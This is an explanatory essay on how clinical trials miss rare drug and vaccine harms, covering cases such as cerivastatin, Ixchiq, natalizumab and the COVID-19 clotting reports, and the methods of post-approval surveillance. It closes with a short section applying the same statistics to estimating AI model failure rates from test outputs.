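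Dose was also a problem. Cerivastatin works in microgram amounts, and companies compete on how far their statins lower cholesterol. Bayer's usual dose was 0.3 milligrams at first, and in 2000 the FDA approved 0.8 milligrams. Reports of rhabdomyolysis were more common at high doses or when patients also took fibrates, so the experience of early users on low doses gave limited reassurance about later users.

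*Reporting bias in medical research* summarizes a review by Psaty and colleagues of documents that Bayer had to produce in court. According to the review, within three to four months of the US launch in 1998, Bayer knew of multiple cases in patients taking gemfibrozil, but it took more than 18 months longer to add a warning to the label that patients must not combine the drugs.

### Ixchiq

Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain that can last for months. Valneva's vaccine, Ixchiq, contains a live, weakened form of the virus. The FDA approved it in November 2023 for adults at increased risk of exposure. Nobody had yet shown that it prevented disease, so the agency relied on a surrogate, the antibodies in vaccinated people's blood.

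The main trial gave Ixchiq to 3,082 people, of whom 346 (11%) were aged 65 or over, including 59 aged 75 or over. *Surveillance for adverse events following use of live attenuated chikungunya vaccine* (Hills, Sutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that once the vaccine was on sale, about 53% of US doses went to people aged 65 or over. Doctors reported six serious adverse events among people vaccinated in the United States in 2024, including confusion, meningitis and heart problems. All six were in men aged 65 or over and began three to five days after vaccination. Hills and colleagues estimated a rate of 82 per 100,000 doses in that age group, or about 1 in 1,200 (95% confidence interval 30 to 180 per 100,000). Voluntary reports cannot prove that the vaccine caused these events, and the number of doses was an estimate.

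De Sá, Machado and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Post-licensure Safety of the Live-Attenuated Chikungunya Vaccine in Older Adults* that at this rate the trial had about a 25% chance of including at least one such event among its 346 older participants. It would have needed about 3,650 for a 95% chance. The trial did have one case, a 66-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat and low sodium, but a single case could not establish a pattern.

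The trial also ruled out less risk for actual users than the participants' average suggested. Two people in the trial had serious events that investigators attributed to the vaccine, which gives an upper limit on the rate of about 1 in 490 for people like the participants. One case among the 346 older people gives a limit of 1 in 73 for their age group. If people of that age receive 53% of doses, the rate among all users could be as high as 1 in 140, even if younger people face no risk.

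#### Signs before approval

The trials gave some warning. About 12% of vaccinated people had fever with at least one other symptom typical of chikungunya, compared with 0.6% of those on placebo. The vaccine could evidently cause a mild version of the disease, and doctors already knew the disease was more dangerous for older people. EMA's *PRAC assessment report on temporary measures* (2025) gives the rate of serious adverse events of any cause as 3.5% among vaccinated participants aged 65 or over and 1.2% among younger ones. Older people fall ill more often anyway, so that difference alone is weak evidence that the vaccine caused harm. But EMA had also listed safety in frail patients with unstable illnesses as missing information when it approved the vaccine.

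In 2025 a large chikungunya outbreak reached the French island of La Réunion, with more than 44,000 confirmed cases and at least nine deaths by late April. Health authorities first offered the vaccine Ixchiq to people over 65 with other illnesses, because chikungunya was most likely to kill them. This was reasonable given the evidence about the disease, but the vaccine had been studied least in this group. One 84-year-old man died with encephalitis (inflammation of the brain), and laboratories found the vaccine virus in the fluid around his brain. A 77-year-old man with Parkinson's disease also died, probably after inhaling food or fluid when his swallowing got worse.

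Later work on La Réunion suggests that age may matter partly because older people are more likely to carry certain antibodies. All three vaccinated patients with encephalitis in one study had antibodies that attacked their own type I interferons, proteins that help the body fight viruses. Surveys have found such antibodies in 0.18% of people under 70, 1.1% of those in their seventies and 3.4% of those aged 80 or over. At those rates, the trial's 346 older participants would have included about five carriers at most. Three patients are too few to confirm the link, and the antibodies would not explain all the other reactions. If the finding holds, though, doctors could test for the antibodies instead of refusing the vaccine to everyone above a certain age.

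By the end of August 2025, people aged 65 or over had received 33% of about 55,900 doses worldwide and accounted for 77% of the 35 serious events. De Sá and colleagues calculate that the reporting rate was about seven times as high in this group as in younger people (confidence interval 3 to 17.5). Some of that gap is because frailer people were vaccinated on La Réunion, and doctors may be more likely to report events in one age group than another.

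#### Different regulators, different users

EMA paused vaccination of people aged 65 and over on 7 May 2025, and two days later the US agencies recommended a pause for people aged 60 and over. In July, EMA announced that its pause would end and that the vaccine should be used only where the risk of infection was significant (*Ixchiq*, 2025). FDA lifted its pause on 6 August but suspended the license on 22 August, citing 21 hospitalizations and three deaths, along with the lack of trials confirming that the vaccine prevents disease (FDA, 2025).

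| Place | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | No license. Valneva withdrew its application in January 2026, after the suspension |
| United Kingdom | No license. MHRA restricted use in February 2026 and withdrew the license in October |
| European Union | Still licensed. In June 2026 EMA's committee recommended limiting use to people aged 12 or over at high risk of infection |
| Canada | Still licensed, with updated product information |
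| Brazil | Licensed for ages 18 to 59 at increased risk of exposure, and in use in a pilot program |

In February, MHRA (2026) limited Ixchiq to people aged 18 to 59 without high blood pressure, heart disease, diabetes or chronic kidney disease. MHRA's *IXCHIQ Chikungunya vaccine* (2026) explains that the vaccine was later withdrawn entirely because its benefit for UK travelers no longer outweighed the risk. Serious reactions had occurred mostly in older or ill people, but also in some with no known condition. Valneva (2026) disagrees with the decision, noting that it rested on safety data already known, but did not appeal because it sold few doses in Britain.

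These decisions can be consistent because people differ in how much they gain from the vaccine. A British tourist who spends two weeks abroad has a small chance of catching chikungunya and can take another vaccine that contains no live virus. Someone living through an outbreak in Brazil has much more to gain from the same dose, so a risk that is acceptable for them can be too high for the tourist.

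Valneva also cites Brazil's pilot program, which has vaccinated more than 61,000 people aged 18 to 59 with no new safety concern. This is useful evidence about working-age adults, but it provides none about people over 59. At the reporting rate for people under 65, a group that size would produce about 13 serious reports, so "no new safety concern" doesn't necessarily mean there were no serious events.

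### Why a result needs added knowledge to travel

In *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018), Deaton and Cartwright argue that a trial can establish an average effect among its participants but cannot by itself show where else that effect will occur. They want evidence of a mechanism mainly to decide where a result will hold, whereas Russo and Williamson want it to establish that a drug works at all.

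Random assignment decides which treatment each trial participant gets, not who becomes a participant. As *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* explains, it therefore supports the comparison between the two groups but does not make the participants a sample of future patients, who almost always differ from people who volunteered at particular hospitals.

Cartwright's account of causes explains why this matters. As *Randomized controlled trials versus rough set analysis* sets it out, a treatment causes a recovery if it makes recovery more likely among people who are alike in every other factor that affects recovery. A trial mixes many such groups together, and the drug may help some and harm others. If the effect in group k is E(k), and the group's share of the participants is s(k), then

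average effect in the trial = sum over all groups of s(k) × E(k)

A population with a different mix of patient groups will usually have a different average effect, even if the drug does the same thing within each group. Suppose a drug saves ten lives per 100 patients with healthy kidneys and causes five deaths per 100 patients with bad ones. In a trial that excludes patients with bad kidneys, it saves ten lives per 100. If 30% of users have bad kidneys, it saves a net 5.5 lives per 100, and doctors who follow the trial will raise the risk of death for that 30%.

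Deaton and Cartwright call the other factors that a cause needs to produce its effect "support factors". Cartwright often uses class size as an example. A randomized trial in Tennessee in the 1980s found that pupils learned more in small classes. California cut class sizes across the state in 1996 but gained little, partly because it lacked enough qualified teachers and classrooms. Tennessee's result was right, but it depended on these support factors. Similarly, any safety cerivastatin showed in trials depended on a working CYP2C8 enzyme.

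Deaton and Cartwright do not claim that trials are useless outside the places where they were run. Doctors could hardly prescribe anything if they first had to know every support factor. Many trialists instead assume that a drug's relative effect stays roughly the same across patients unless there is good reason to think otherwise. This is often a good default for benefits. In ISIS-2, aspirin's apparent failure in patients born under Gemini or Libra was almost certainly chance, and doctors who acted on every such exception would deprive many people of useful treatment.

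The default assumption that trial results apply to other patients is much less reliable for harms. Spironolactone's effect on potassium depends heavily on the kidneys, and adding a fibrate to cerivastatin raised the risk of rhabdomyolysis roughly 200-fold. Both harms depended on how the body clears a substance, which researchers can study in small experiments. Deaton and Cartwright's argument that applying trial results requires additional knowledge is therefore most persuasive for harms of this kind, and the knowledge is easiest to get.

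### Broad trials, reweighting and health records

#### Broad trials

One remedy is to enroll the kind of people who will use the drug. A pragmatic trial has few exclusions and takes place in ordinary care. In 2020, RECOVERY enrolled patients with Covid-19 at 176 British hospitals, and its comparison of dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, with usual care involved 6,425 people. Deaths within 28 days fell from 25.7% to 22.9%. The average hid a large difference between patients:

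| Patients at the start | Died with dexamethasone | Died with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| On oxygen without a ventilator | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| On no oxygen | 17.8% | 14.0% |

For patients who needed no oxygen, the result was consistent with no effect or with harm. A trial restricted to ventilated patients would have found a larger benefit, and doctors might then have given the drug to everyone in the hospital. The investigators planned this comparison in advance, which makes it more credible than a comparison of arbitrary subgroups.

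Broad trials also have drawbacks. Investigators in ordinary clinics follow patients less closely and may miss adverse events, and a varied group makes a modest effect harder to detect. A broad trial may also include too few people from a vulnerable group to put a useful upper limit on their risk. If 2,000 people take the drug in a pragmatic trial and 5% of them have kidney disease, seeing no cases of a harm in that subgroup excludes only rates above about 3%.

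#### Reweighting

Reweighting uses the trial that already exists. Statisticians count each participant more or less heavily so that the trial matches the target population, the people who will use the drug, on characteristics such as age and sex. EMA's figures for Ixchiq make an easy example. People aged 65 or over were 9.6% of the 3,610 vaccinated participants, and 3.5% of them had a serious adverse event, against 1.2% of the rest. The average was therefore 1.4%. With 53% of doses going to older people, as in the United States, the same rates give

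0.47 × 1.2% + 0.53 × 3.5% = 2.4%

The adjustment makes each older participant count about ten times as much as a younger one, so the estimate depends heavily on about 12 older people who had events.

Cole and Stuart (2010), in *Generalizing Evidence From Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations*, applied the method to an HIV trial with 1,156 participants. Adding a third drug to two others cut the rate of AIDS or death in the trial by 49% (95% confidence interval 23% to 67%). After they reweighted the participants by age, sex and race to resemble people newly infected in the United States, the estimated reduction was slightly smaller, at 43%, and much less certain, with an interval from 0 to 67%.

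Reweighting works only if the drug has the same effect on users and participants who match on the measured characteristics. The trial must also include every kind of user. Reweighting cannot make a trial without frail patients represent them, and if no participant suffered a particular harm, the estimated risk of that harm remains zero whatever the weights.

#### Emulating trials in health records

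Health records include many people whom trials leave out. In target trial emulation, researchers write down the randomized trial they would like to run, then select patients from existing records as if enrolling them. They compare patients who started one drug with patients who started another, and adjust for the differences they can measure.

The US project RCT-DUPLICATE used insurance claims to imitate 32 randomized trials and checked the results against those of the real trials (Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2023, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*).

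| | All 32 trials | 16 closely imitated | 16 less closely imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trial and emulation results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |

This agreement is impressive for data that insurers collected to pay bills. But Wang and colleagues decided which trials had been closely imitated after seeing the results, so the correlation of 0.93 may overstate how well the method works. The project also mostly tested outcomes common enough for a trial to measure. Agreement on heart attacks does not show that claims data would reveal a rare harm, especially one that doctors often fail to record.

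A large database does not automatically represent future users either. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, a critique from October 2026, points out that records cover the people who got a drug, not everyone who should have. It describes a study of buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, that included fewer than a fifth of eligible patients in the health system for US military veterans, who differ from other Americans.

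The worst problem is that doctors choose who gets a drug, and they often give it to the sickest patients for reasons that never reach the records. *Heart failure medication after a first hospital admission* describes an attempt to reproduce RALES by matching patients on spironolactone with similar patients who did not take it. About 80% of those on the drug survived the first year, much as in the trial. But they seemed to die much more often than their matches, although RALES had found that spironolactone cut deaths by 30%, probably because doctors had prescribed it to patients who were already doing badly. Researchers could recognize the mistake because a randomized trial had already measured the drug's effect. The same mistake would have been much harder to detect in the patients RALES excluded, because no such trial existed for them.

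## Finding rare harms after approval and deciding what to do

Once a drug goes on sale, far more people take it than took part in its trials, so harms too rare to show up before approval begin to appear. Someone then has to notice the cases, work out whether the drug caused them, and decide whether to keep it on sale.

### Reports from doctors and patients

The simplest form of post-approval surveillance is the spontaneous report, in which a doctor, pharmacist or patient tells a regulator or company about a harm that a drug may have caused. The European Medicines Agency, in *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026), asks people to report even when it is unclear whether the medicine was responsible. These reports can cover every drug on the market and harms that nobody thought to look for.

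Most harms go unreported, however. According to the review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, under-reporting may be as high as 94%. Even for toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin comes away in sheets, Canada's national system received reports of only 4% of the 674 cases that occurred over six years. If doctors report 6% of cases and a drug harms 1 user in 10,000, about 500,000 people have to take it before the regulator can expect three reports.

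The reports also don't show how many people took the drug, so they cannot give a harm rate. Disproportionality analysis works around this by checking whether one harm makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. Here is an invented example:

| | Liver failure | All other events | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 499,000 | 500,000 |

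Liver failure makes up 2% of reports about the new drug and 0.2% of reports about other drugs, so the proportional reporting ratio is 10. The new drug easily meets a common rule for deciding which drugs need a closer look. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes the rule, which requires at least three reports of the harm, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square value of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

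A ratio of 10 does not mean that the drug multiplies the risk by ten, because the ten reports could have come from 5,000 users or 5 million. Reports of unrelated harms also change the ratio. If patients sent in another 4,500 reports of nausea, liver failure would make up only 0.2% of the drug's reports and the ratio would fall to 1, although the risk of liver failure would be the same.

News coverage, lawsuits and duplicate reports distort the numbers further, according to *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*. In October 2026 the US health department announced a plan to pay doctors who report suspected side effects of vaccines (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). The payments would probably reduce under-reporting, but a jump in reports after they began would not be evidence that vaccines had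 become more dangerous.

Researchers outside the regulators now publish many of these analyses, and few people follow them up. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, searched for later studies of 56 suspected new reactions to 24 drugs and found none that confirmed a reaction. One suspected reaction was miscarriage after antiviral drugs, and a later study found no link with poor birth outcomes. Regulators or companies may have checked others without publishing, so the 56 aren't necessarily false alarms, but doctors can't tell which ones to take seriously.

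The method works best for harms that rarely happen without a drug, such as torsades de pointes, and is poor at finding extra heart attacks.

### Linked health records

Insurance claims and hospital records link people's prescriptions to their later illnesses, so they show how many people took a drug, which spontaneous reports do not. FDA's Sentinel System uses such records to monitor drugs, and a sister program covers vaccines and other biologics, according to *Leveraging real-world data for safety signal detection and risk management*. CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration with health-care organizations, has operated since 1990, according to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*. The study of 1.3 million RotaTeq doses used Sentinel to find the vaccine's small risk of intussusception.

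An analyst usually starts with a suspected harm, counts the cases among people who have recently started the drug, and compares that count with the one for similar people on another treatment. For a new vaccine, the Datalink's analysts can repeat the count every week and compare it with the number of cases they would expect without the vaccine. They have to allow for the extra false alarms that repeated testing produces.

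Health records miss harms that doctors don't record or that appear after a patient changes insurers. A database may also include too few users of a rare-disease drug to reveal a rare harm. As with spironolactone, a drug can look harmful because doctors gave it to their sickest patients.

Tests of these systems may overstate how well they find new harms. Analysts often check whether a method can rediscover well-known reactions, but doctors record a reaction differently once they know to look for it.

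### Comparing people with themselves

A self-controlled study includes only people who had the illness in question and compares how often they fell ill shortly after a dose with how often they did at other times. Whitaker, Farrington and colleagues (2005), in *The self-controlled case series method*, work through an example with ten children from Oxford who had viral meningitis in their second year of life. Doctors suspected that the cause was a measles, mumps and rubella vaccine containing the Urabe strain of live mumps virus.

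From earlier studies and the time mumps virus takes to multiply, the researchers chose days 15 to 35 after vaccination as the risk period. Nine of the children had this 21-day period during the year, always in its first half, which lasted 182 days. Eight of the nine fell ill in that half, five of them inside the risk period and three in the other 161 days. The relative risk is therefore about

(5 / 21) ÷ (3 / 161) = 12.8

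With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2.5 to 82. But if the vaccine had no effect, five or more of the eight cases would fall inside the risk period only about 1 time in 1,200. The full method uses all ten children to estimate how the risk changes with age, and gives 12.0.

Age matters because only one of the ten children fell ill in the second half of the year. Without adjusting for age, the comparison would be five cases in 21 days against four in 344, a relative risk of 20.5. Part of that increase would come from comparing children just after vaccination with the same children at an age when they rarely get meningitis.

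In this design, each child serves as their own comparison. Genes, family income and long-term health stay the same throughout the year, so they can't explain the result even if nobody measured them. The researchers also didn't need to know how many children had been vaccinated, which the hospitals couldn't tell them. A larger analysis confirmed the link, and Britain changed its vaccine.

For the same reason, the method gives no absolute risk. A relative risk of 12 could mean one extra case per thousand children or one per million, and finding out which requires a count of vaccinated children. The method also works poorly for illnesses that develop gradually and for drugs that people take every day for years, because there may be no clean period for comparison.

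The result can be wrong if the illness affects whether people get the dose. *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination* (Hippisley-Cox, Patone and colleagues, 2021) found fewer hospital admissions in the four weeks before vaccination, probably because people who had just been in hospital postponed their dose. Including those weeks in the baseline would have made the vaccines look more dangerous, so the researchers analysed that period separately.

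### How often drugs leave the market

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed products withdrawn for safety reasons, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. Liver damage was the most common cause, accounting for 81 products (18%), followed by immune reactions (17%). Deaths contributed to a quarter of the withdrawals.

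For 71% of the products, the best evidence before withdrawal was case reports, a category that also includes some small comparative studies. The share fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for the 26 launched from 2000 to 2008. Relying on case reports can be reasonable when the harm almost never happens without the drug, but mistakes are more likely when the harm is common anyway.

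Among drugs launched after 1960, the median time from the first published report of the harm to the first withdrawal in any country was 3 years, and a quarter took 8 years or more. Harms of newer drugs were first reported sooner after launch, but the delay between report and withdrawal did not consistently shrink. An earlier study of drugs linked to deaths, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), found that 47% of those launched after 1950 stayed on sale for more than two years after the first reported death.

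Those delays include time spent finding out whether the drug caused the harm, and the reviews cover only drugs that regulators or companies eventually withdrew. Most published suspicions never reach that stage. In 1997, five journals published case reports of 63 suspected reactions. Controlled studies later supported three of them, and 52 had no detailed follow-up.

Only 43 of the 462 products (9%) were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 (39%) were withdrawn in a single country. The reviewers did not know where each drug had been sold, so these figures overstate how much countries disagreed. Countries did reach different decisions on the same evidence about the painkiller metamizole. A death linked to it was first reported in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974, Sweden brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, and other countries kept it on sale with new warnings.

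### New warnings after US approval

Most harms found after approval lead to a warning instead of a withdrawal. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues followed all 560 new drugs that FDA approved from 2001 to 2019 for a median of 12 years. FDA took at least one significant safety action on 130 of them (23%). It added boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a US label, to 14.5% of the drugs and issued safety communications for 13.8%, but only 1.4% left the market for safety reasons, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*.

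A 2007 law gave FDA the power to require safety studies and label changes after approval. Among drugs with a safety action in their first five years, the median time from approval to that action fell from 3.1 years before the law to 1.8 years after it. The share of drugs with such an action also fell, from 20.7% to 14.4%, though that drop could be due to chance. Fewer warnings might mean safer drugs or missed harms, and we can't tell which from these figures.

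Drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long to reach their first safety action as other drugs, as one would expect if few people take them before or after approval. By contrast, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 new cancer drugs with accelerated approval had a safety action, typically within about two years. That count includes ordinary label warnings, so it is not comparable with the 23%. Only two of the 52 left the market for safety reasons.

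### What the trials could have shown

The table compares the size of the safety database with later estimates of the harm rate.

| Product and harm | People given it before approval | Later estimate of the rate | Chance of at least one case in the trials | Time on the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotaShield, bowel obstruction | 7,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 14 months |
| Troglitazone, liver failure | 2,510 | 1 in 3,000 to 10,000 | 22 to 57% | 3 years 2 months (US) |
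| Bromfenac, liver failure | 1,195 (long-term trials) | 1 in 10,000 | 11% | 11 months |
| Trovafloxacin, liver failure | About 7,000 | 1 in 11,000 to 180,000 | 4 to 48% | 18 months until restricted to hospitals |
| Mibefradil, drug interactions | About 3,400 | No reliable estimate | Unknown | Just under 12 months |
| Natalizumab, brain infection | About 3,100 | 1 in 1,000, from the trials themselves | One occurred, but doctors misdiagnosed it | 3 months until suspended |
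| AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine, clotting | 12,000 | 1 in 50,000 to 100,000 | 11 to 21% | 3 months until age limits (UK) |
| Janssen COVID-19 vaccine, clotting | 21,900 | 1 in 310,000 | 7%, and one occurred | 6 weeks until paused (US) |

The estimated rate of liver failure with trovafloxacin, an antibiotic, depends heavily on how many cases went unreported. The FDA knew of 14 cases after about 2.5 million prescriptions, or 1 in 180,000. If doctors had reported only 6% of cases, the true rate would have been about 1 in 11,000.

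Four of the drugs were approved in 1997. Senior lists seven of the 39 new drugs FDA approved that year as having later left the market, including cerivastatin, the weight-loss drug sibutramine and two forms of trovafloxacin. That is 18%, compared with 1.4% of drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. The comparison exaggerates the difference because 1997 was an unusually bad year, but the difference is still too large to dismiss.

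Mibefradil, a blood pressure drug sold by Roche as Posicor, blocked liver enzymes that clear many other medicines. Those medicines built up in patients' blood, and some patients had dangerous heart rhythms or muscle breakdown. The first label warned against combining it with three drugs, and the list grew to more than 25 within a year. As with cerivastatin, small laboratory studies are better than large trials at finding such interactions.

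Sibutramine stayed on sale for almost 13 years, far longer than mibefradil, because the harms it made more likely, heart attacks and strokes, are common anyway. A trial of about 10,000 older patients with heart disease or diabetes eventually found these events in 11.4% of people on sibutramine and 10.0% of those on placebo.

### Natalizumab

Natalizumab (Tysabri) is an antibody that keeps immune cells from moving from the blood into the brain, where they cause the damage in multiple sclerosis. In its main trial, 17% of patients on the drug had a lasting increase in disability over two years, compared with 29% on placebo. The FDA approved it on 23 November 2004, based on the first year's results.

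Three months later, natalizumab's makers, Biogen and Elan, suspended sales. Two patients in another trial, taking natalizumab with a second drug, had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or severely disables. The cause is the JC virus, which more than half of adults carry harmlessly. PML is almost unknown in people with multiple sclerosis who are not on such drugs, so two cases were enough to implicate natalizumab.

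Investigators then reviewed about 3,100 trial participants and found a third case. A man with Crohn's disease had died in December 2003, and his doctors had recorded a brain tumor. When investigators re-examined the tissue, they found PML. The trials were therefore large enough to produce a case almost a year before approval, but nobody recognized it.

Three cases in 3,100 patients, treated for an average of about 18 months, gave a rate of about 1 in 1,000. In March 2006, the FDA's outside advisers heard from patients who wanted the drug back and voted unanimously for its return. It went back on sale that summer, generally for use without other drugs that affect the immune system. Every US patient, prescriber and infusion center had to join a monitoring program, and staff asked about new symptoms before each monthly infusion.

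By early 2012, doctors had found 212 cases among about 99,600 patients, or 1 in 470, and 22% of the 212 had died. The rate of cases was twice the trial estimate, mainly because the risk grows with time on the drug and most trial participants had taken it for less than two years.

A blood test for antibodies to the JC virus made the risk much easier to manage. Researchers had blood samples taken before the illness from 54 of the patients with PML, and all 54 had antibodies. By the rule of three, at most about 5.5% of PML cases should occur in people who test negative. The rates per 1,000 patients in early 2012 were:

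| Patients | PML cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No antibodies | 0.09 |
| Antibodies, no earlier immune-suppressing drugs, first two years of treatment | 0.56 |
| The same patients in years three and four | 4.6 |
| Antibodies and earlier immune-suppressing drugs, years three and four | 11.1 |

The first figure assumes one case, although researchers had seen none, because an estimate of zero would have been too optimistic. The FDA approved the test in January 2012. Doctors repeat it, usually every six months, because a patient who tests negative can catch the virus later.

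An average risk of 1 in 470 would have been a poor guide for almost everyone. The risk was more than 20 times lower for patients without antibodies and five times higher for those in the last row. Patients in the highest-risk group can switch drugs, which became easier as new treatments for multiple sclerosis arrived.

### Clotting after adenovirus vaccines

AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine uses a modified adenovirus, a relative of some cold viruses, to carry genetic instructions into cells. About 12,000 people received it in the trials behind its approval, far more than for most drugs. Britain began using it on 4 January 2021, and the EU approved it on 29 January.

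In early March, doctors in several European countries reported blood clots in recently vaccinated people, many of them young and healthy. The clots were often in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain. The patients also had very few platelets, which was strange because platelets help clots form. Denmark paused the vaccine on 11 March, and Germany did so on 15 March. German officials had seven reports of clots in the brain's veins after 1.6 million doses, when they expected about one. If the vaccine did not affect the risk of these clots, the chance of seven or more cases would be about 1 in 12,000.

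Doctors found the harm quickly because health services vaccinated millions of people within weeks, and because the combination of symptoms was unusual. At 1 case in 100,000, a million doses produce ten cases. A trial would have needed to vaccinate 300,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

By 22 March, European regulators had reports of 86 cases, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million vaccinated people, or about 1 in 290,000. British doctors who searched actively for cases later estimated higher rates, of about 1 in 100,000 for people over 50 and 1 in 50,000 for younger people.

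Hippisley-Cox and colleagues checked the suspicion with records of 29 million vaccinated people in England. Clots in the brain's veins were 4.0 times as common in the second week after AstraZeneca's vaccine as at other times (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 7.7), though only 119 people in the whole study were hospitalized with such clots. The risk of venous clots of all kinds rose by 10%, too little to notice from individual cases. In the second week after a positive COVID-19 test, that risk was about 14 times the usual level.

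The study also found more clots in the brain's veins in the third week after Pfizer's vaccine, which contains no adenovirus. That vaccine is not known to cause clots with low platelets, so chance or undiagnosed infections may explain the result.

By 9 April, researchers in Germany and Norway had found antibodies in patients' blood that activate platelets, much as in a rare reaction to the blood thinner heparin. Doctors could then test for the antibodies and treat patients without heparin. Knowing this part of the mechanism helped patients survive, although nobody had needed it to find the harm.

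Janssen's vaccine, also based on an adenovirus, caused the same disorder. US agencies paused it on 13 April, after six cases among about 6.8 million doses, and lifted the pause ten days later. One case had occurred in its trial, in a 25-year-old man, although the chance of seeing any was only about 7%. Investigators had stopped the trial to investigate and found no clear link. That was a reasonable judgment, because a single case of a rare illness is weak evidence. Regulators therefore need a second source of data after approval.

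### Weighing a rare harm against the benefit

The rate of a harm does not by itself determine whether a drug stays on sale. FDA's reviewers also consider how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how much the drug helps, and how far the risk can be reduced. Natalizumab caused a deadly infection in 1 patient in 470 but stayed on sale because it prevented a lasting increase in disability in about 120 of every 1,000 patients treated for two years. Mibefradil probably killed a far smaller share of its users, but it was withdrawn because dozens of other drugs also lowered blood pressure and FDA saw no special benefit to justify the danger.

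Short of withdrawing a drug, regulators can add a warning, forbid the drug for certain patients, write to doctors, require further studies or suspend sales, according to a 2015 study by Onakpoya and colleagues. Warnings depend on doctors acting on them, and for troglitazone and bromfenac too few did. Natalizumab's program was easier to enforce, because infusion centers could refuse to treat anyone who had not enrolled. No similar check was practical for a blood pressure pill with more than 25 forbidden drug combinations.

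The balance can also differ between groups of patients. On 7 April 2021, British regulators published estimates by the Winton Centre at Cambridge of what AstraZeneca's vaccine would do for 100,000 people over 16 weeks, when few people were catching the virus:

| Age | Intensive care admissions prevented | Serious clotting cases caused |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
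| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 |

Britain offered people under 30 a different vaccine, and a month later extended this to people under 40. For people in their thirties the vaccine still prevented more harm than it caused, but other vaccines could protect them without the clotting risk. The balance of benefit and harm also depended on how fast the virus was spreading. At ten times the exposure, the vaccine would have prevented 6.9 admissions among people in their twenties. Denmark, which had few infections and other vaccines on the way, dropped AstraZeneca's entirely in April, while the World Health Organization kept recommending it to countries that had few alternatives.

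The estimates leave out milder illness, deaths outside intensive care and protection of other people, all of which favor the vaccine. They also treat an admission and a clotting case as equally bad, which is a rough simplification.

Withdrawing a safe drug also does harm. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, count 166 drugs that left the US market between 1955 and 2026. Manufacturers discontinued more than half of them, often for commercial reasons. One was a doxylamine pill for nausea in pregnancy, which its maker stopped selling in 1983 after lawsuits claimed it caused birth defects. Large studies found no such effect, but American women had no approved drug for the condition until FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

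Onakpoya and colleagues argue for earlier formal studies and for temporary suspensions while those studies run. A suspension is easier to reverse than a withdrawal, as natalizumab's return shows, and it usually does little harm when patients have other treatments. It can do more harm in a pandemic. Germany's pause of AstraZeneca's vaccine lasted only four days, but polls afterward found that most German and French respondents considered the vaccine unsafe, when it was much of the supply their governments had to offer.

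## Estimating from tests how often an AI model will misbehave

If an AI model produces 10,000 test outputs without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 1 in 3,300, the same as for a drug that harmed none of the 10,000 people who took it. But models get far more use per test than drugs do. If 1,787 people take a drug before approval and a million take it afterward, there are about 560 users for every person tested. A popular model may answer a billion queries a day, or 100,000 for each of the 10,000 test outputs. If it failed once in every 3,300 queries, it would fail about 300,000 times a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 billion test outputs without a failure.

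The true rate could be far below the limit. The estimate also depends on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries, as above, and repeats the calculation under different definitions.

### What counts as one observation

In a drug trial, n is the number of people exposed. For a model, n is the number of independent draws from real use. Each draw is a query chosen at random from those users will send, together with one reply to it. The reply also depends partly on chance, because models usually pick their words with some randomness and can answer the same query well once and badly the next time.

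Many replies to a few queries provide much less evidence about how often a model fails than the same number of replies to different queries. The stress-testing study collected 100 replies to each of 90 prompts from each model, or 9,000 replies per model. If a model had no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 1 in 3,000, but only for those 90 prompts. Even if the prompts were a random sample of users' queries, as many as 3.3% of all queries (3/90) could reliably cause a failure without any of them appearing in the test.

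Failures tend to cluster on particular inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on math problems made by filling templates with names, places and numbers. The names and places made little difference, but failures were concentrated on a few values of some of the numbers. For templates with no failures, the study gives an upper limit of 5.3 in a million on the failure rate, which is what a million trials without a failure would give with a two-sided 99% interval. This limit applies only to problems built from the same template.

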